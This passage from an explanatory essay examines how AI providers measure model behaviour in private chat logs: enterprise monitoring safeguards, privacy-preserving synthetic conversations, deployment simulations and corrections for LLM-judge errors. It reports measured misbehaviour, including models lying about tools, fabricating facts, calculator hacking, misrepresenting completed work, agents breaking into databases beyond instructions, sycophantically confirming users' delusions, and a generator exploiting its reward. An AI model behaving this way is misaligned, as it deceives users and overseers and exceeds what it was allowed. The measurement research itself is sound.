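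Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. The policy took effect on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic, it changed the terms only for organisations with zero data retention, since the company already stored consumer chats. Many regulated businesses found the policy difficult to accept. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative, designed with more than 100 customers, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

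Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a bank can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypt them with its keys and log who reads them. Automated systems examine a rolling window of recent conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They can also detect agents that do more than their users intended, for example by breaking into an internal database. When the systems find something, the bank receives a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or replies, and the bank's staff investigate. Pogorelec reports that employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and that nobody may use them to train models.

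The provider's software still has to read the conversations to check them. Anthropic's announcement mentions no enclaves or attestation, so the bank can't verify for itself which program reads them, whereas a phone can with Google's key service. The bank does gain control over storage. It can see access in its own logs and could withdraw the keys, though it would then presumably lose access to the models that require monitoring.

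The safeguards entered public beta in late November 2026. They are available on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and will come to Microsoft Foundry later. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google's version, the cloud company runs the checks and the data never leaves its systems. Until the safeguards were ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic does not charge for the safeguards, but customers who store their own data pay their cloud company for storage and transfers.

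OpenAI began testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that customers can keep the data themselves or store it with OpenAI, encrypted with their own keys. OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal but not the underlying text.

If a bank's agent breaks into a database, Anthropic's system alerts the bank, which may prefer not to tell anyone. Counting such alerts across customers would show how often agents exceed their instructions in real work, but Anthropic has not announced plans to collect or publish those counts.

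## Synthetic conversations in place of real ones

Instead of using enclaves or customer-held keys to keep people away from real conversations, a provider could publish artificial ones, which anyone could read because no user wrote them. The idea comes from official statistics. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed that agencies publish records of simulated people in place of their survey respondents' records. Reiter recalls in *Synthetic Data*, a review of the thirty years that followed, that most experts doubted any agency would do it.

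Under Rubin's plan, an agency fits statistical models to its survey, draws a new random sample from the population, and uses the models to fill in the answers these people might have given. It repeats this several times and publishes every version as fully synthetic data. An analyst runs the same calculation on each version, and the differences between the results help show how much uncertainty the modelling added. In the same journal issue, Roderick Little suggested partly synthetic data, which keeps the real respondents and replaces only some of their answers. The US Federal Reserve does this in its survey of household finances, replacing sums of money that could identify someone.

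The models often produce one variable at a time, each depending on those already drawn:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₁) · f(x₂ | x₁) · f(x₃ | x₁, x₂).

For a health survey, the agency might draw an age, then an occupation given that age, then an illness given both. Someone who finds a 58-year-old music teacher with lymphoma in the file learns little about a neighbour of the same age and occupation, because the combination may have arisen by chance.

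An attacker learns more about a person if the model has in effect copied her record. Reiter gives the example of a survey with four yes-or-no variables in which only one person has a particular combination of values. If the agency draws synthetic records in proportion to how often each combination occurs in the real data, that combination can appear only because that person was in the survey. In a synthetic file as large as the original, it would appear about 63% of the time.

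### Checking results on the real records

The US Census Bureau used synthetic data for a business database that it could not release in any other form. The database gives the payroll and number of employees of every US business establishment with paid staff since 1975. It comes from tax records, and the law keeps confidential even the fact that a business filed. A few businesses are so much larger than the rest that the noise needed to disguise them would have made the file nearly useless.

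Another of the Bureau's synthetic files links a survey of income and benefits to tax and social security records. Researchers developed their analysis on the synthetic records, then sent the code to the Bureau. Staff ran it on the real records, checked the output for disclosure risks and returned it, in as little as seven working days. On its *Synthetic SIPP Data* page, the Census Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish without this step, called validation. In a lighter check, called verification, researchers learn only how closely the synthetic and real results agree. Reiter warns that both leak information, because each result releases more information from the same records.

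Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, measured how much these checks matter for the income file, which covers about 783,000 people. The median error was 8% for descriptive figures such as averages and 24% for results from statistical models, though the latter falls to 12% if one analysis of disability insurance is excluded. The synthetic data led to the same statistical conclusion as the real data for 63% of the model estimates, missed a real relationship for 33%, and suggested a false or reversed one for 4%. A researcher who finds an effect in this file can therefore be fairly hopeful that it is real, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

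The file was least accurate where its models had left something out. It tended to be less accurate on changes in each person's earnings over time, possibly because the models mainly described earnings in each year. When Stanley and Totty merged in outside data not used in the synthesis, the synthetic results had almost no relation to the real ones. Artificial conversations have the same limit. They can show that an assistant endorses more false beliefs in one language than another only if whatever produced them captured that difference.

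### Three ways to write artificial conversations

The simplest method is to give a language model an aggregate description, such as Clio's title "Write to doctors about diet during medical treatment", and ask for conversations that fit. If the description is safe to publish, so are the conversations, because the description is the model's only input. The model invents everything the description leaves out, so the conversations contain no new evidence about users. They are still useful for tests like Clio's, where testers needed to know each conversation's topic in advance.

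A provider can instead fine-tune a generator, meaning it trains an existing language model further on the real conversations, with differential privacy built into the training. For each conversation *i*, the training software computes a gradient gᵢ, the adjustment that would make the model better at reproducing that conversation. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, adds up a batch of *B* of them and adds noise:

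g = (1/B) · [Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

The limit keeps the music teacher's conversation from shifting the model by more than a fixed amount, and the noise is large enough to hide a shift of that size. After training, the provider can generate as many conversations as it likes without using more of its privacy budget, because this post-processing doesn't use the real conversations again. But the training software must read the real text, which some data owners don't allow.

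Private evolution avoids showing the real text to the generator. Suppose a provider wants 2,000 artificial conversations based on 250,000 real ones:

1. A model writes 2,000 conversations from a general prompt that uses no private data.
2. Software inside the provider's protected system computes an embedding of every real and artificial conversation. Each real conversation then votes for the artificial one closest to it. The teacher's might vote for a chat about asking a cardiologist whether diet can replace a drug.
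3. The software adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the noisy counts.
4. The model paraphrases the winners to produce new candidates, and the vote repeats, typically for about ten rounds.

At ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, ten rounds would require noise with a standard deviation of about 13 votes. The average candidate gets 125 votes, so popular ones would still stand out, but the noise would hide the teacher's single vote and the votes of the 3 conversations in the small cell. If the teacher had 20 conversations, she would have 20 votes, and her protection as a person would be weaker. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) tests this kind of exposure with attacks on private evolution. The attacks succeeded far less than the theoretical limit allows, but came closer to it when the private data was highly random text.

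Private evolution works only if the model's first attempts are reasonably similar to the private data. *MAPLE* (2026) notes that when those attempts are far off, the method may need many more rounds or make little progress. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, says private evolution handles such gaps less well than private fine-tuning. It recommends fine-tuning for large collections and looser privacy budgets, and private evolution for small collections or an ε below 1, where it expects fine-tuning to produce poor data.

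### How well private methods imitate real chats

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, combine the two approaches by training the generator on noisy votes. Each real conversation xⱼ scores every artificial one by similarity instead of choosing a single favourite. The generator's reward for an artificial conversation *d* is

R(d) = (1/n) · [Σⱼ min(sim(d, xⱼ), c) + noise],

where *n* is the number of real conversations and *c* caps each score. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write text that earns high rewards. Left alone, the generator learns to exploit the similarity measure, so the reward falls to zero if another model, GPT-4o, judges that the text has strayed from its prompt. In a test on medical abstracts, removing this check raised the similarity score but made the data less useful.

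Xu and colleagues treated WildChat as if it were private. For each method, they trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on 2,000 artificial chats and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in real ones.

| What GPT-2 learned from | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats from an untrained generator | 33.0% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Private evolution | 43.5% | 43.6% | 42.4% |
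| DP-RFT | 45.0% | 45.4% | 45.3% |
| Real chats, with private training | 47.1% | 48.0% | 51.0% |

The private methods clearly score higher than plain prompting, and a stricter ε barely lowers their scores. But a model can become better at predicting tokens by learning how chats usually sound, even if it learns little about what happened in them. Private evolution also scored lower than DP-RFT but better reproduced the contrast between short questions and long answers.

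*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether private methods preserve content, using facts that could not have been in the models' earlier training data. One collection describes invented creatures, and the other contains news published after the models were trained. Roughly 200 or more separate texts support each tested fact. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original texts and then wrote synthetic versions. A fresh copy of the same model trained on those versions and then answered questions about the facts.

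| What the model learned from | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Original texts | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic texts, no privacy | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic texts, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

Synthetic text can evidently carry facts, but private training removes most of them, even at privacy budgets so loose that they guarantee almost no privacy. At ε = 10, the model did worse on the news than if it had learned nothing. The texts still looked right, and the creature texts fell only from 0.83 to 0.73 on a 0-to-1 measure of overall resemblance. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues suspect that the limit on gradient size causes the loss of facts, because names and numbers are hard to predict and so tend to produce large gradients, which the limit shrinks most.

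Private evolution did even worse. A smaller model trained on its output answered 0.2% of the creature questions correctly, compared with 1.0% for the same model without that training. The method uses votes to select only among texts its generator can write, and a generator whose training data didn't include a creature can't describe its attributes correctly.

A new failure in an assistant resembles one of these unknown facts. Before GPT-5.1, a generator would probably not have written a chat containing calculator hacking, so there would have been no such chat for real conversations to vote for. Synthetic chats may preserve familiar behaviours such as flattery better, because these are closer to style. Even so, the 500 false beliefs about illness in the running example are few by the standards of these tests, since private synthetic data began to help on the news questions only when about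 600 articles supported a fact.

Noise can also make synthetic data include behavior that was absent from the real data. *SYNAPSE* (2026) describes a system that counts how often people use each of many AI tools, adds noise to the counts, and generates artificial requests to match the noisy counts. At ε = 4, between 16% and 44% of the 1,602 tools with no recorded use received artificial requests, depending on the cutoff for the noisy counts.

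### The replies come from the generator

A more basic problem for studying behaviour is that the generator writes both sides of a synthetic conversation, and better privacy methods won't fix this. Suppose the assistant endorsed 50 false beliefs in 250,000 synthetic conversations, compared with 500 in the real ones. The 50 mostly reflect how the generator writes an assistant. A generator trained to be careful about medical advice might write an assistant that corrects the music teacher, although the real one agreed with her.

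A provider could make the rate of the mistake in the synthetic conversations match the real rate by telling the generator how many conversations should contain it. But the provider would first have to count the mistakes in the real logs, and it could publish that count with noise added, so the synthetic conversations would add illustrations but no evidence.

The artificial user's messages are more useful than the generated replies. A researcher can discard the replies, send the messages to the model under study and grade its answers. Those answers are real behaviour, and the researcher can repeat the test on any model from any company. The test measures how often the model fails with artificial users. That rate matches the rate with real users only if the artificial messages resemble real ones in whatever triggers the failure. If the conversation continues past the first reply, a second model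 has to play the user and respond. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates whole conversations this way to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception.

### Answering real conversations with a new model

An intermediate design keeps the real user's messages and replaces only the last reply with one from an unreleased model. OpenAI described it in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and developed it into the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues tested. If the unreleased model agreed that fasting was curing the music teacher's lymphoma, it would be responding to a real person's words, but she would never see the mistaken reply.

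The privacy protection is weaker than with synthetic text, because models inside the company process what she wrote, and automatic redaction may leave in details such as her choir. But the results are far more informative about behaviour, as the forecasts for GPT-5.4 show. Here are some of the 20 types of misbehaviour that the team tracked, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
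|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted small or large decreases in three behaviours that became more common. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 releases.

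Before the release, the team registered a prediction that its forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better, so the prediction failed. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was closer for 8. A provider could therefore use it to warn of large changes, while last month's rate remains a good guess for everything else.

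The final forecasts were also not strictly made before release, because the team improved its system after GPT-5.4 came out, though before looking at the real rates. The team later corrected errors in the comparison figures, after which the advantage over OpenAI's set of difficult prompts was only marginally significant.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment, so that any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had reproduced ChatGPT's working conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve users, and says it has since fixed the problem. This is encouraging because engineers can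 correct their software more easily than they can predict how users will change.

Agents are harder to simulate. Their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model make up the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

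The 120,000 sessions in this experiment came from OpenAI's staff. To do the same with customers' sessions, a provider would need to keep copies of the customers' code and files, so for agents, a more realistic simulation means collecting more private data.

### Replaying public messages

Outsiders can use the same design with public chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had five OpenAI models answer about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Of the resulting estimates, 95% were within a factor of 11 of the rates in ChatGPT. That is imprecise, but the most common behaviour was about ten thousand times as common as the rarest. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to the real one, even though the WildChat conversations are older than the behaviour.

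The estimates were much worse for behaviours linked to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model has completed, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. WildChat contains little such work, and two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. The sample is also a poor source of long, emotional exchanges in which a false belief grows stronger.

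Sheahan and Carroll then sent 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 possible pairs. So Petri's invented users may work about as well as real ones for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether everyday failures predict serious ones or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect everyday failures too.

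They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this test would not have revealed a preference that both share.

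## How accurately these methods measure a model's behaviour

When a language model (the "judge") grades conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, anyone can read the conversations and check the grades. With private logs, often no person reads the conversations, and researchers get only the judge's counts. Much of what outsiders know about how models behave with real users comes from counts like these.

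### What judges have found in private logs

Anthropic trains Claude to hold certain values but can't be certain that the training worked, so it set out to observe which values Claude expresses in real conversations. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues had a model pick out the values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of conversations. They first dropped conversations that called only for facts, which left a little under half. The resulting list has 3,307 values, but that number depends partly on wording, since a model that writes "clarity" in one place and "clear communication" in another can turn one value into two.

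Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers the about 2.9% of conversations in which people sought emotional support or personal advice. Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations. Either a tactful or a sycophantic assistant could have produced that rate, depending on how often users wrote something that deserved an objection.

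Some behaviour can be measured by counting, without any judgement. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study of how much autonomy people give to agents, which covered millions of interactions in the programming tool Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API (the interface that other companies' software uses). Ordinary software can count how often users let Claude Code act without approving each step, which happened in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of experienced users' sessions. The study also assessed whether the agents' actions were risky, which takes judgement, so that result is less certain than a count of approvals.

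The most detailed of these studies, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from about a week in December 2025 for ones that could harm users by distorting their beliefs, moral judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user meant harm. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion is severe.

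The most common severe rating was for distortion of beliefs, at 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe rating, compared with about 5% in healthcare and under 1% in software development. Clio's cluster descriptions add detail to these rates. In one cluster, the assistant wrote "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them.

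Sharma and colleagues call these ratings "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they found signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Privacy rules limited the team to one conversation at a time, so the count excludes users who regretted a message but didn't say so in the same chat. The real rates are probably higher.

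Anthropic deletes most conversations too soon to study trends in them, so the team looked for one in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the models released just before then. One alternative they suggest is that better models give people fewer reasons to complain about failed tasks. Troubling conversations would then make up a larger share of the rated ones without becoming more common.

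### Why behaviour is harder to label than topics

Anthropic warns researchers that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics. Tamkin and colleagues did not test Clio on questions about the assistant's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so their 94% accuracy figure can't support findings about either.

A conversation's topic is usually plain from its words, but whether the assistant endorsed a false belief also depends on what is true, on tone, and on where the judge draws the line. For example, the assistant agreed with the music teacher that her fasting seemed to be working. On the scale above, one careful reader might rate this as validating a questionable belief and another as confirming a dangerous delusion. Even the number of true cases in the running example, 500, depends on the definition used.

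Sharma and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level. This is a looser test than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The test also doesn't measure how well the judge separates moderate from severe cases, and the 0.076% rate of severe cases depends on that distinction. The study clustered 7,200 conversations that Opus had rated moderate or severe for distorted beliefs. If Opus had rated even one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the 1,140 severe ratings would be wrong.

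The judge and the assistant were also both Claude models, so they may share blind spots that only a comparison with people can reveal.

The wording of the question also causes errors. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will give an answer even when the conversation doesn't support one. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Similarly, if researchers ask "What false belief about an illness did the assistant endorse?" without allowing the answer "none", many of the 249,500 conversations without the problem will end up in clusters that describe one.

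Clio also tends to overstate harm. Under the prompt for naming clusters, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour "are slightly preferred", which is sensible because Anthropic also uses Clio to catch abuse. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. The resulting labels can describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats as "overconfidence". A label also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in its cluster, so a cluster called "Endorse fasting as a cancer treatment" could consist largely of people asking what they may eat before a scan.

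A badly worded question can make a whole set of results unreliable. Anthropic withdrew every answer to one question in an outside study by Oxford researchers because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Sharma and colleagues had a milder problem when they looked for users who treat the AI as an authority, at the extreme by calling it "Master". When they clustered the conversations their judge had flagged, the second most common pattern was the reverse, with users telling the AI to call *them* master. Clustering can therefore help check a judge with little effort, since nobody had to read a transcript to find this error. The check is not fully reliable, because the team also found that cluster summaries did not always match the conversations behind them.

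Errors in assigning conversations to clusters matter less. Roughly 3% of conversations don't clearly fit their cluster, and about 10% cover several topics but go into only one cluster, but these errors would not change a finding that people often ask about diet during cancer treatment. A comparison between two clusters is less reliable, because Clio draws the boundaries differently each time it runs. If a cluster about endorsing patients' beliefs has 400 conversations in one run and 250 in the next, the assistant may not have changed, since the second run may have put the other 150 under "Support patients emotionally".

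### A small error rate and a rare behaviour

Suppose the provider avoids all these problems. It asks a fixed question, "Did the assistant endorse a false belief about an illness?", and lets the judge answer no. Of 250,000 conversations, 500 are true cases. The judge catches 90% of them, or 450, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 249,500, or 2,495. The provider would then report 2,945 cases, almost six times the real number, and only 15% of the flags would be right.

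Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, and epidemiologists have long had a correction for it. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the share of true cases that the judge catches and *f* the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total is

q = s · p + f · (1 − p),

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here *q* is 2,945 out of 250,000, or 1.178%. The formula gives (1.178% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.2%, the right answer.

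The formula needs both *s* and *f*, and its result is very sensitive to *f*. If the provider believes that the judge wrongly flags 1% of conversations without the problem when the real figure is 1.1%, the corrected count comes out at about 780 instead of 500. To measure *f*, people have to read conversations and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Suppose they read 1,000 conversations without the problem and find that the judge flagged 10. By chance, they could easily have found 7 or 13 instead. With 12, the corrected rate would have been below zero.

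Reading flagged conversations is far more efficient. Suppose reviewers read 300 of the 2,945 flagged conversations and find that 15% were flagged correctly. That implies about 450 true cases among the flagged conversations. Since the judge catches 90% of true cases, dividing by 0.9 gives an estimated total of 500. The table compares these errors with sampling error and with the privacy noise from the earlier example, in which each person has a budget of ε = 1 and contributes at most 20 conversations.

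| Source of error in the total of 500 | Typical size, in conversations |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 22 |
| Privacy noise | 28 |
| Judge, uncorrected | 2,445 too many |
| Judge, corrected after people read 1,000 ordinary conversations | 880 |
| Judge, corrected after people read 300 flagged conversations | 65, if the 90% is exact |

Privacy noise is therefore a minor problem for the total. To get the error from reading ordinary conversations down to 28, people would have to read about a million of them, four times the whole sample. Noise is also easier to handle because the provider knows its typical size exactly and it is as likely to raise the total as to lower it. A judge's false alarms always raise the total, so averaging over more months doesn't reduce the error they cause.

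In small groups, by contrast, the noise can be larger than the judge's error. If the cell with a true count of 3 covers 1,500 conversations, the judge would report about 18, which is six times the true count, but noise of 28 would be larger than either count.

Judge error also distorts comparisons, which people often trust more than totals. If the true rate doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%, the flagged share would rise by only 15%, because most flags are false alarms and their number would stay the same. If the judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of conversations in one language and 1% in another, the flagged share would be 42% higher in the first language even if the assistant behaved identically in both. A provider looking for failures specific to small languages would need to measure *f* in each one.

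The 300 flagged conversations are also awkward to read because they are mostly from people writing about an illness, who have more reason than other users to object to a stranger reading what they wrote. Reading flagged conversations also can't show how many cases the judge missed. In this example, it misses 50 cases, which are among the 247,055 conversations it didn't flag. A person would have to read about 4,900 of those, on average, to find one.

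### Election questions and very low rates

The 1% in this example is an assumption, and some judges do much better. Before the US midterm elections, Anthropic ran Clio on 250,000 conversations to see how people used Claude for politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives the results as percentages. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the sample consisted of US consumer conversations from September 21 to 27, so the percentages convert directly into counts.

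| What the conversation involved | Share | Number in 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Breaking Anthropic's rules on elections | 0.002% | 5 |

The last two rows represent very few conversations. EconoTimes reports that the 0.01% is the upper end of Anthropic's 95% range. If so, the judge probably found about 15 requests. If the 0.002% is the rate Anthropic observed, chance alone could plausibly produce anywhere from about 2 to 12 cases. If it is also an upper end, it could represent a single conversation.

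Such low rates limit how common false alarms could have been. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations would have reported about 2,500 requests for voting advice, so this judge's false alarm rate can't be much above 0.01%. These requests are hard to mistake for anything else, whereas endorsing a false belief can be hard to distinguish from sympathy. The counts don't show how many cases the judge missed, however, and people who break the rules have a reason to disguise what they are doing. The sample also leaves out the API, where someone could generate political spam in bulk.

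A low reported rate is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit on the true rate. If the judge detects a share *s* of true cases and the reported rate is *q*, the true rate can't be higher than *q*/*s*, apart from sampling error. Sharma and colleagues' headline claim is that severe distortion of beliefs occurs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. This holds as long as their process detects at least 76% of severe cases. Their first filter keeps almost 90% of conversations with any moderate or severe rating. If it does as well on severe cases alone, Opus has to recognise about 84% of the severe cases it receives to reach 76% overall. That seems likely enough, but the published test doesn't confirm it, because it counts a match even when Opus rates a severe case as moderate.

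The choice of denominator affects the measured rate as much as the judge does. Requests for voting advice make up at most one in 10,000 of all conversations, but between 1 and 2% of conversations about elections.

The date of a measurement also matters. The finding that people rarely ask Claude how to vote was accurate for September, but Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the September share. If 1 to 2% of those users still asked whom to vote for, the rate among all conversations would have been 0.06 to 0.1%. The actual rate was probably higher, since people asked for help deciding much more often in judicial races and on ballot measures, where they had less information.

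Comparing this with the previous election is harder. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* quotes Anthropic's figures, which put election-related use at under 0.5% for most of that year's campaign and just over 1% in the final weeks. Those percentages cover all of Anthropic's products, including the API, where much of the traffic comes from business software that never discusses an election. The rise from 1% to 5% therefore reflects both a change in behaviour and a change in what Anthropic counted.

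An outside analysis, *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* by freesystems, reached a similar conclusion about 2026. It found that Americans get information from Claude, not recommendations, and seek more of it near elections. This is some reassurance that Anthropic didn't pick a flattering summary. But the analysis uses another Anthropic dataset, the Economic Index, so it can't reveal mistakes Claude made in labelling the conversations.

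### Checking a judge without reading everyone's chats

The easiest improvement is to let the model answer that a conversation contains nothing relevant. Anthropic recommends including an explicit "nothing notable" option in any question asked about every conversation, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations before clustering them. To measure how common something is, it recommends fixed categories, which also let others repeat a study. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts so that other providers could run them on their own models, though differences in the results could come from the companies' users as well as their models.

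A provider can also have a second judge check the first one's flags. If the second judge also catches 90% of true cases and wrongly accepts 1% of the others, the 2,945 flags shrink to 430, of which 94% are right. This assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because the conversations the first judge wrongly flagged are the ones that look most like real cases. If the second judge accepted 30% of those, about 1,150 flags would remain, and only 35% would be right. A second judge from another company might share fewer of the first one's mistakes, but the provider would then have to send private conversations to a competitor or run the competitor's model itself.

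A provider can estimate how many cases a judge misses by testing it on artificial conversations. For example, it can have a model write 1,000 exchanges in which the assistant endorses a false belief, then count how many the judge catches. This test is likely to overstate the share of real cases the judge catches, because a model told to write a false belief tends to write an obvious one.

People eventually have to read some real conversations, and it is least objectionable to read those whose writers agreed to it. Volunteers' conversations are a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs but a better guide to a judge's mistakes, because a judge that misreads sarcasm will do so whoever wrote it. The overall false-alarm rate, *f*, still depends on what people write about, however. Suppose all 2,495 false alarms come from conversations about health, and such conversations are half as common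 among volunteers. Reviewers would then measure *f* as 0.5% instead of 1%, and the corrected count would be about 1,900 instead of 500.

A provider can solve this by correcting for the judge's errors within each topic. If 12,500 of the 250,000 conversations are about health, the judge wrongly flags about 21% of the health conversations without the problem. Reviewers can measure that rate on volunteers' health conversations, even if few volunteers wrote them, and apply it to everyone's. Clio's accuracy on topics helps because a provider can sort conversations by topic much more reliably than it can judge them. The method still fails if volunteers who discuss their health write about it differently from people who keep it private.

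Surveys provide evidence that doesn't depend on an automated judge. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. They also ran a 28-day experiment with nearly 1,000 people. Both on the platform and in the experiment, very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

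A classifier can detect that someone writes to ChatGPT affectionately every night, but only the person can report feeling lonely when it is unavailable. That makes it worth connecting people's answers to their accounts, despite the added privacy risk. The combined data doesn't show whether using ChatGPT more makes people lonelier or lonely people use it more, because the experiment assigned people to different kinds of conversation, and to text or voice, but let them choose how long to use it.

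Even very large surveys can be skewed by who chooses to take part. Nearly 81,000 people accepted Anthropic's invitation to describe how they use AI and their hopes and fears about it, but people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to accept.

A more serious limitation is that users can't report a failure they haven't noticed. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But users were much less positive when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. If a survey asked the music teacher whether the assistant had helped her, she would quite possibly say yes.

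## Letting outside researchers ask the questions

The companies that hold the logs chose the questions in most of the studies described so far. A company can report its answers honestly and still never ask a question whose answer would embarrass it. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Statistical offices have long let outsiders use confidential records to answer their own questions, and in 2026 Anthropic tried something similar.

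### Research data centres and the Five Safes

A research data centre is a controlled place where approved outsiders analyse confidential records. The US Census Bureau runs a network of them with universities and other agencies. A researcher submits a proposal, passes a background check and swears to keep the data confidential for life. Breaking the oath can mean up to five years in prison. She then works on records without names, in a secure room or over a remote connection. She can't copy anything out herself, and staff check any table of results before she can take it home.

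Suppose the researcher wants to export the table that breaks down the 500 endorsed false beliefs by language and region. The checker would block the cell with a count of 3, check whether anyone could work out that count by subtracting other cells from the totals, and compare the table with the project's earlier exports. Statistical models usually pass more easily, because a coefficient estimated from thousands of people rarely reveals anything about any one of them.

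In the early 2000s, staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes, a framework for deciding how researchers may access data. An office using it considers whether the project is a proper use of the data, whether the researchers are trustworthy, whether the setting prevents copying, how much the data itself could reveal, and whether the outputs could identify anyone. It can relax one of these controls if it tightens others. Anyone can download WildChat and use it for anything, so its users' privacy depends almost entirely on how well the redaction worked. A research data centre can offer far more detailed records because it also controls the projects, the researchers, the setting and the outputs.

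| | Research data centre | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | The office approves each proposal | Anthropic's legal and privacy teams approve each set of questions |
| People | Vetted researchers, bound by law | Three groups Anthropic already knew, bound by contract |
| Settings | Researchers run their own analysis in a secure environment | Anthropic's staff run Clio on its servers |
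| Data | Individual records without names | No individual records |
| Outputs | Staff check what leaves | Staff check what researchers see |

The main difference is in the settings and data rows. The researchers in Anthropic's pilot could not look at a strange record and find out why it was strange, as a researcher in a data centre can.

### From proposal to published aggregates

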